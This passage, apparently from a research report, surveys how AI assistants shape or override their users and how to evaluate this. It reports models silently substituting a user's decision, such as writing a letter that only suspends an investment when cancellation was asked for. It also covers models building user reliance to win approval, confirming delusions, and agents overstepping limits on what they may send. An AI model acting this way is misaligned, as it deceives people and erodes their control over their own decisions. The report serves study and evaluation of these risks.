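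total = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ), where θₜ₊₁ depends on θₜ and aₜ

Here, s is the situation and a is the system's action. The system can raise the total by serving the person's preferences better or by giving the person preferences that are easier to serve.

Suppose a woman loves jazz, and her music service finds jazz she rates at 6 out of 10 on average. She would rate pop at 2. If the service plays her nothing but pop for a month, her taste changes, and from then on she rates pop at 9. The designer could add up a year of monthly ratings in three ways:

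| Whose ratings count | Keep playing jazz | Switch to pop |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at the time | 12 × 6 = 72 | 2 + 11 × 9 = 101 |
| Those of the woman at the start of the year | 12 × 6 = 72 | 12 × 2 = 24 |
| Those of the woman at the end of the year | 12 × 6 = 72 | 12 × 9 = 108 |

Counting the ratings she gives at the time seems the most natural method, but it rewards the service for changing her taste. Counting the ratings her later self would give rewards this even more strongly, because the service can shape the taste used to judge it. Counting her earlier self's ratings removes that reward, but it would also discourage a change she might be glad of, such as learning to enjoy opera. Using her ratings at the time also requires assuming that a 9 from her as a pop fan means as much as a 9 would have from her as a jazz fan.

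Another possible standard is how her taste would have developed without the service. But somebody would have to guess at that, and her taste might then have depended on advertising or on whatever her flatmate played. Treating those influences as the proper standard is also a choice. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight definitions of what the system should aim for and find that each either permits influence people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be much use. A system that considers only its next action has less incentive to change anyone's taste, but may still do so by accident.

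### What people rate highly in real conversations

User ratings help train many AI systems, so it matters whether people give high ratings to conversations that could lead them away from their own values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines this in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly had a language model rate each conversation's potential to cause such a distortion. Anthropic gives these rates for the severe cases:

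| Potential distortion | Example of a severe case | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment | The person relies on the AI for moral judgments in general | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | The person leaves decisions in many parts of life to the AI | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were far more common, with each kind appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8 percent had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with under 1 percent in software development. Some people asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and sent it unchanged. A few came back and expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me".

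In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential were rated thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the AI's advice and showed signs of regret, but above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Training a system to win users' approval could therefore encourage such conversations. Anthropic's own training signal, tested on artificial examples, neither encouraged nor discouraged them much.

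The definition excludes the loss of a skill unless the person needs it to see the world accurately, work out what matters to them or act on it, so most of the pupils who learned less maths with a chatbot would not appear in these figures. The researchers also saw each conversation on its own. If someone's values had drifted over a year of talking to Claude, their latest conversation could still look true to their values.

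### Influence through advice alone

An assistant that can't buy tickets or send messages may seem safe, because people can ignore what it tells them. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, shows mathematically how such an assistant could still gain control. His model tracks ε, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) εₜ + η (1 − εₜ)

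The number η is how much a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Oberman's example is a driver who comes to rely on an app's directions and a year later can't find the route alone.

In the model, the assistant earns approval in every round, and people who rely on it more approve more. It can give its most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. Suppose the less helpful answer lowers approval by 0.1 now and raises it by 0.01 in every later round, with each round counting 5 percent less than the one before. In a conversation of 15 rounds, giving that answer in the first round adds 0.097 in later approval, which is less than the 0.1 lost. With one more round it adds 0.102, so the assistant builds reliance instead, even though its reward is defined the same way.

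A test before release could miss this entirely because each message has little effect on its own. Erasing the assistant's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance, and a fixed limit on reliance protects some of the person's remaining control. Neither measure undoes decisions the advice has already steered, and both would make a personal agent less useful, since people want an agent like Ruth's partly because it remembers them for months.

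The numbers are invented, and the person in the model either follows the advice or ignores it, whereas a real driver might conclude from a detour that there is traffic ahead and pick a third route. Oberman also leaves changes in the person's goals to later work. The driver in the model still wants to go to the same places, so the model explains how someone could lose control without any change in their goals.

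### When the assistant holds someone to an earlier self

Conversely, an assistant that remembers someone can use its picture of them to overrule what they ask for now. Yang (2026) studied this problem in *When History Overrides Intent*.

In a test by Yang, six AI models each spent ten rounds talking to a simulated executive about a senior employee he had removed. The executive then reversed his position and asked for an email or announcement to carry out the new decision. The models wrote it in 197 of 270 cases. GPT-5.5 always did, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 4 of 45 cases and usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests without any earlier conversation, they wrote the text all 130 times, so the earlier conversation caused the resistance. However, the executive gave no reason for changing his mind, and newer models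 may behave differently.

In another test, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out that decision. In 36, the model wrote an email that merely paused or delayed the plan to go public.

Yang then tested how people react to such a substitution. In an imaginary investment task, 360 participants decided to withdraw their money and asked a scripted assistant for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without telling them the difference. Three-quarters sent it. When rating how likely it was that the assistant had questioned their decision, they gave barely higher scores than people who got the right letter.

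Of the 45 who sent the wrong letter, 11 still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel, and the other 34 said they wanted to suspend. Many would have changed their minds anyway, since 43 percent of people who got the right letter also ended up preferring suspension, but 70 percent of those who got the substitute did. Some may have noticed the change and liked it, while others may have adjusted their account of what they wanted to fit what they had sent.

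In another group, the assistant first asked participants whether they wanted to hear its opinion. Only 61 percent of this group sent a letter, compared with 88 percent of those whose assistant simply complied, but all of this group's letters were cancellations. Yang concludes that asking has a drawback and belongs in high-stakes decisions. The participants could not edit the letter and risked no real money, so people might read more carefully when closing an actual investment.

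### Friends change people too

Suppose Dan drags Ruth to a choir rehearsal, and a year later she loves singing. Few people would object that he changed what she wants, and teachers, parents and books do the same. If all good company changes people's preferences, an assistant could avoid doing so only by being useless or absent. Sharma and colleagues partly agree, since they don't count changed behaviour or deference as disempowering in itself. An objection to an assistant's influence therefore has to show that something was wrong with how it influenced the person, and people often propose three signs of this.

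One test is whether the influence is concealed. The unmarked suspension letter was wrong partly because people could have objected if a sentence had pointed out the change. But disclosure doesn't always help. Warnings did not protect people from biased writing suggestions, and *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports that labels made no difference to how persuasive policy messages were. The labeling result needn't be a worry, because a good argument is just as good when a machine wrote it. The test also misses accidental influence, where nobody is hiding anything. Jakesch and colleagues point out that a language model can favour an opinion without its developers knowing.

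Another sign is that the influence bypasses the person's reasoning. The 2026 follow-up offers some evidence of this, because people who read the assistant's arguments as a list changed their opinions less than people who got them as suggestions while writing. If the arguments alone had persuaded them, the list should have worked about as well, unless people read it less carefully. This test is useful for opinions on the death penalty but works badly for tastes, since Ruth came to enjoy choir music by hearing it, not because Dan argued for it.

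The last is how hard the change is to reverse. Ruth can leave the choir, while a driver who has forgotten the roads can't easily go back to navigating alone. Designers should be more careful with changes that are harder to undo, but this difficulty doesn't determine whether the influence is legitimate. Learning to read is practically irreversible and nobody should regret it, and a lie can be wrong even if the person finds out the next day.

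None of these signs is enough alone, but together they distinguish many cases. Dan's invitation was open, Ruth could judge the singing for herself, and she could stop going. The substituted letter was hidden, came with no reasons, and would have been awkward to take back. Slanted writing suggestions are harder to classify because the text is visible and only the pattern is hidden.

An assistant's influence can also be broader than a friend's. Ruth has several friends, who pull her in different directions, but the same agent may suggest her dinner, her music and her messages. It also serves millions of other people. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* notes that a biased model used by enough people could shift a whole population's view of a policy, which a single friend like Dan could not do.

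Asking Ruth whether she is happy with how she has changed is reasonable but not enough, because the agent helped to shape her and her memory of what she used to want may have shifted too. When she first hands over a task, the agent could therefore ask her to write down what she hopes for, then show her the dated answer a year later without suggesting which version of her was right. If she agrees, it could also stop drafting the Sunday messages for a month and see whether she writes, rings or does neither. Her choice still wouldn't show what she would have done if the agent had never offered drafts, because she would already have had months of them.

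## Testing whether an assistant helps or overrides

Pausing the Sunday drafts would show how well Ruth keeps up one habit without her agent. Judging the whole agent is harder, because it acts dozens of times a day and she notices only some of what it does. A thorough evaluation has six steps. Researchers have used most of them separately, but no published evaluation of a personal agent seems to combine them.

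### 1. Choose the comparisons

A company that wants to know whether its agent helps people has to find out how they would have managed otherwise. It can randomly assign volunteers to have no assistant, an assistant that helps only on request, or the same assistant but with the ability to act on its predictions as well. Comparing the two groups with assistants isolates the effect of anticipation, whereas comparing the anticipatory assistant with no assistant would also include the effect of the help it gives on request.

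The company should subtract the time people spend checking and repairing the work from the time the assistant saves them. Suppose an assistant that waits for requests saves Ruth 70 minutes a week, but she spends 5 minutes checking its work, while an anticipatory one saves her 90 minutes, but she spends 30 checking. The anticipatory one does more work but saves her 60 minutes overall, compared with 65 for the other.

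Ruth could also switch between arrangements from week to week, but a bad week can affect how she judges the next. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026), 30 people read logs of an agent's work over a simulated week. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent that had shown the right amount of initiative overstepped, for instance by acting without the approval its user had asked for, even though its work was correct. In one sequence, trust started at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43 after the agent returned to good behaviour. The order of the arrangements should therefore be random and differ between people.

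Tests should also compare the timing of help separately. In a study by Oh and colleagues, participants accepted correct help only 27 percent of the time when it competed with what they were doing, but accepted help prepared overnight 98 percent of the time, even though it needed correcting in the morning.

### 2. Record corrections and reversals

Suppose Ruth's agent takes 1,000 unprompted actions in a month and she undoes 30 of them. Its maker could advertise a 97 percent acceptance rate. The 30 reversals are fairly good evidence of mistakes, although she may have changed her mind about a few. The other 970 actions are much weaker evidence of success, because she may have liked them, not noticed them, or found them too trivial to fix. If the maker hid the undo button in a menu, the acceptance rate would rise even though the agent hadn't improved.

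A low rejection rate can mislead in the same way. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with a simulated user, played by another language model, that could accept or reject each proposal. The user rejected only 6.4 percent of Gemma 3 4B's proposals, the lowest rate of the seven models, but accepted only 16 percent. It ignored three-quarters of the proposals and looked for more information first, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the proposals came too early.

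An evaluator should therefore record edits, ignored offers and repeated instructions as well as reversals, and note how long each correction took.

### 3. Measure what the person felt

The simplest way to measure sense of agency is a questionnaire. Collier and colleagues used four statements, one of which was worded negatively (the robot arm "did NOT move in the way I intended"), which helps identify people who agree with everything. Participants' answers to the four were fairly consistent, so the statements probably measured much the same feeling.

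Ordinary usability questionnaires are less suited to assistants that anticipate what users want. *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers validated common questionnaires, such as the System Usability Scale, only on systems that wait for the user. These questionnaires often don't measure whether people consented to unrequested actions and felt in control of them. An evaluator could ask users separately whether they liked the result, whether they minded not being asked, and whether they could have stopped the action.

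Psychologists also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. People tend to judge the gap between an action and its effect as shorter when they caused the effect themselves. In 2002, Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras had people press a key that produced a tone a quarter of a second later, then use a fast-moving clock hand to report when each event happened. People placed the key press about 15 milliseconds later and the tone about 46 milliseconds earlier than when they judged each event alone. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch instead, the twitch and the tone seemed further apart.

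Researchers disagree about whether binding measures agency. In 2012, Buehner found that the gap also seemed shorter when a machine caused the effect, and argued that binding comes from seeing one event cause another. In 2019, Suzuki and colleagues found that people in virtual reality showed just as much binding when they watched a virtual hand press a button as when they pressed it themselves. The magnetic pulse result still suggests that intention can add to binding, but that result may also occur because an involuntary twitch seems less like the cause of a tone.

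Dewey and Knoblich found in 2014 that binding did not correlate with people's own ratings of control. Some psychologists explain such mismatches by distinguishing an immediate feeling of agency from a considered judgment about it. Binding also may not measure agency at all. Until this is settled, a change in binding between two versions of an assistant is useful evidence only if the versions look alike to the user and differ in who caused the result.

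Binding also requires an action that has an effect a moment later. An evaluator could measure binding with a robot arm, alongside the disagreement angle between the user's command and the arm's movement. But Ruth didn't press anything before her agent bought the ticket, so she has no gap between action and effect to judge.

### 4. Audit what went unnoticed

To find the mistakes that Ruth let stand, an evaluator picks 100 of the remaining 970 actions at random and asks her about them. Suppose she would not have chosen 12. If the sample is typical, about 116 of the 970 were mismatches, and the 30 she undid bring the total to 146:

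(30 + 970 × 12/100) / 1,000 ≈ 15%

Counting only reversals gave a mismatch rate of 3 percent, because Ruth had caught only about one mismatch in five. The estimate from the sample of 100 is rough, so the true rate could plausibly be between 10 and 22 percent, but even 10 percent is over three times the reversal rate.

If Ruth first sees that her agent accepted a dinner invitation, she may conclude that she would have accepted it too. The evaluator should instead show her the invitation and her calendar as they were that day, ask what she would have wanted, and only then reveal what the agent did. Mixing in some invented actions that she would clearly have refused would also help. If she approves half of these, she is probably overlooking many real mismatches too.

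A random sample can easily miss rare, serious mistakes. If the 970 actions included five, a sample of 100 would miss all of them 58 percent of the time. The evaluator should therefore check every action that spent money, contacted someone or can't be reversed, and sample only from the rest.

An audit of actions also misses what the agent ignored, such as Ruth's note with the three hotels, so the evaluator has to trace her contributions separately.

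### 5. Withdraw the assistant and test again

People can perform well with help and badly once it is gone, as the pupils who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did. The evaluator should therefore test people without the assistant before they start using it, as soon as they lose access to it, and again a few weeks later. If Ruth struggles with her expenses on her first day without the assistant but manages by the end of the week, she was probably rusty or waiting for help. If she still can't do them a month later, she has more likely lost the skill.

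The people who got help only on request must take the same tests, or the evaluator can't tell whether anticipation caused the loss. The trial also has to be long enough to show the effects of repeated interventions, which may only become visible over time. For this reason, *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (Kaur, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls for long studies in everyday settings.

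Stopping the agent's suggestions can also reveal whether it has changed people's preferences. If people who were given suggestions keep ordering curry after they stop, while people who never had them order a mixture, the agent has probably shaped the first group's taste, or at least their habits.

### 6. Induce a failure

The last step is to plant harmless faults and see whether the person catches them. The agent might file a lunch in the wrong place, or address an email to the wrong Dan, with a safeguard that keeps it from being sent. The evaluator records whether Ruth notices each fault, how long she takes, and whether she can correct it. The test needs more than one fault because even if Ruth catches 80 percent of them, she will miss any given one a fifth of the time.

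The evaluator also needs to count the agent's correct actions that the user reverses by mistake. A user who undoes everything would catch every fault but would hardly benefit from having an agent.

Some of the planted faults should leave no trace in the usual places, because people who rely on automatic checks tend to miss those. The test should also include an emergency stop, since Summer Yue discovered only during a real failure that she couldn't stop her agent from her phone. Participants have to agree to planted faults in advance, which probably makes them more watchful than usual, so the results will tend to be optimistic.

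### HumanAgencyBench

These steps take months and need real users. Developers also want tests they can run quickly on each new model. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, built one for chat assistants. It covers six behaviours:

- **Ask Clarifying Questions:** the user leaves out something essential, and the assistant should ask about it.
- **Avoid Value Manipulation:** the user cares about something odd, such as palindromes, more than money, and the assistant should respect that.
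- **Correct Misinformation:** the user's message contains a false statement and no request, and the assistant should point out the mistake.
- **Defer Important Decisions:** the user asks the assistant to make a major life decision, and it should leave the decision to them.
- **Encourage Learning:** a student asks for guidance without the answer, and the assistant should help without giving it away.
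- **Maintain Social Boundaries:** the user proposes a relationship, such as a romantic one, and the assistant should decline and explain its limits.

For each behaviour, the model GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 user messages and rated their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000 and chose 500 varied ones from these. Another model, o3, then scored each assistant's answers by deducting points from ten. An assistant lost seven points, for example, for giving a student the final answer. The table shows the average for all 25 models and the scores of one recent model from each developer, in percent.

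| Behaviour | All 25 models | Claude 4.1 Opus | GPT-5 (Thinking) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | 24 | 62 | 81 | 9 | 78 | 3 |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | 42 | 35 | 56 | 65 | 54 | 66 |
| Correct Misinformation | 40 | 79 | 85 | 18 | 67 | 36 |
| Defer Important Decisions | 39 | 58 | 44 | 81 | 14 | 47 |
| Encourage Learning | 34 | 62 | 33 | 35 | 32 | 24 |
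| Maintain Social Boundaries | 33 | 24 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 41 |
| Average | 35 | 53 | 53 | 38 | 43 | 36 |

Newer models weren't consistently better. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, 55 percent. The Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 percent on social boundaries, but Claude 4 Sonnet scored 13 percent. The newest models tested date from August 2025, so the scores are poor evidence about current products.

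Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the scores as a leaderboard. The averages combine behaviours that respect a user's wishes with others that resist them. In the tests of important decisions, the user gives reasons, such as stress, for wanting the assistant to decide, and the assistant scores well by declining. Some people would see that refusal as overriding them. Each test is a single message to a chatbot that can't take actions, so the benchmark leaves out most of what Ruth's agent does.

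Using a language model as the judge makes a test of this size affordable, but the judge may be wrong. Sturgeon and colleagues had three other models rescore 20 of the assistants and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha ranged from 0.72 to 0.80 between pairs of judges, and all the judges ranked the assistants in a similar order.

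The researchers also had 468 people score 900 answers. o3 agreed with the average human score more than a typical participant agreed with the average of the others (0.58 versus 0.32). But when people disagree this much, their average opinion is a weak standard. The model judges may also agree partly because they share blind spots, which adding more judges wouldn't expose.

### Benchmarks for proactive agents

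Other benchmarks test agents that take the initiative. Some of them reward useful initiative and have little or no penalty for unwanted acts. *π-Bench* (2026) gives agents 100 tasks in which a simulated user leaves some needs unstated, and calculates:

proactivity = (needs met without being told + needs the agent asked about) / all unstated needs

An agent that handles eight of ten unstated needs scores 80 percent for proactivity, even if it also makes five changes nobody wanted. A separate score for the finished work might catch some of these changes. But the formula gives asking as much credit as guessing correctly, so an agent gains nothing by guessing when it could ask. GPT-5.4 had the highest proactivity score, 67 percent.

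*ProactBench* (2026) uses a judge instructed to fail purely reactive answers and pass suggestions that address a need the user hasn't signalled. *Beyond Reactivity* (2025) tests whether an agent can search a user's data, find a problem and choose the right action. These skills help an agent find things to do rather than leave things alone.

Other benchmarks count unwanted offers, but the penalty can be weak. *Proactive Agent* (2024) introduced an early benchmark on which its best model achieved an F1 score of 66.47 percent. F1 combines precision, the share of offers that people wanted, with recall, the share of needs that led to an offer:

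F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If people want help half the time, an assistant that offers it every time has a precision of 50 percent and a recall of 100 percent, so its F1 is 67 percent. The early model behaved almost like this. *PRISM* (2026) gives its precision as 49.78 percent, which implies a recall of nearly 100 percent. PRISM's own system estimates separately whether a person needs help and whether they would accept it. It reduced the share of unwanted offers from 50 to 23 percent with almost no loss of recall.

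*AgentAbstain* (2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one task and hold back on the other. The main score depends on both, so an agent that always acts scores zero. However, the tasks start from explicit requests, so they test restraint more than the ability to predict a person's goals.

Nathani and colleagues' benchmark requires the agent to ask before acting, and unwanted proposals lower the agent's acceptance rate. But the simulated user doesn't see what the agent does after getting approval, so it can't easily object if the agent does more than it approved. *KnowU-Bench* (2026) checks whether phone agents hold back after a user has rejected their help, and reports that they struggle to.

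Restraint matters most in the benchmark by Pei and colleagues, where human judges could accept a decision to do nothing. At 623 shared points in the scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened far more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. It gained 6 percentage points from additional good interventions but lost 21 by failing to hold back. In one scenario, the agent was allowed to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Claude Opus 5.5 read this restriction but added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, and the judge marked the message as excessive.

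Oh and colleagues' benchmark gives simulated users different preferences about how far an agent should go, and tests whether the agent matches those preferences over seven to ten simulated days. The best model, Claude Opus 5, matched them only 52 percent of the time. Language models that judged how much users would trust the agents mostly overlooked whether the agents matched these preferences. Their ratings correlated with the quality of the work (r = 0.70), whereas the human participants lost trust after a single overstep. A benchmark that relies on model judges may therefore give a high score to a competent agent that oversteps.

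Pei and colleagues avoided that problem by using people, but their judges rated each response separately, on behalf of an invented user, so the ratings couldn't reflect how annoying a tenth interruption would be. Simulated users have no skills to lose and don't gradually stop reading the log. Benchmarks can screen out a bad agent before anyone uses it, but only tests with real people can detect these slower losses.

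### Which test detects which problem

The first four rows of this table cover the ways an assistant can override someone. The last two cover losses that make overriding harder to notice or resist.

| Problem | Sign that reveals it | Test that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant settles something the person hadn't decided | The person would have chosen differently, even if they never undid the action | Audit a random sample, asking for the person's choice before revealing the assistant's |
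| The assistant acts against a command | An action contradicts an instruction, or the person keeps making the same correction | Compare the log with the person's instructions, and order the assistant to stop in the middle of a task |
| The assistant leaves no room for the person's contribution | The assistant doesn't use what the person started or offered | Trace the person's contributions, and compare the result with help on request |
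| The assistant changes what the person wants | The person's choices move towards its suggestions and away from what they wrote down beforehand | Compare people with and without suggestions, then withdraw the suggestions |
| The person loses a skill | They do worse alone than before they had the assistant | Withdraw the assistant and test at once and again weeks later |
| The person loses oversight | They miss faults, or notice them too late to act | Plant harmless faults and record what they catch, how quickly, and whether they can repair it |
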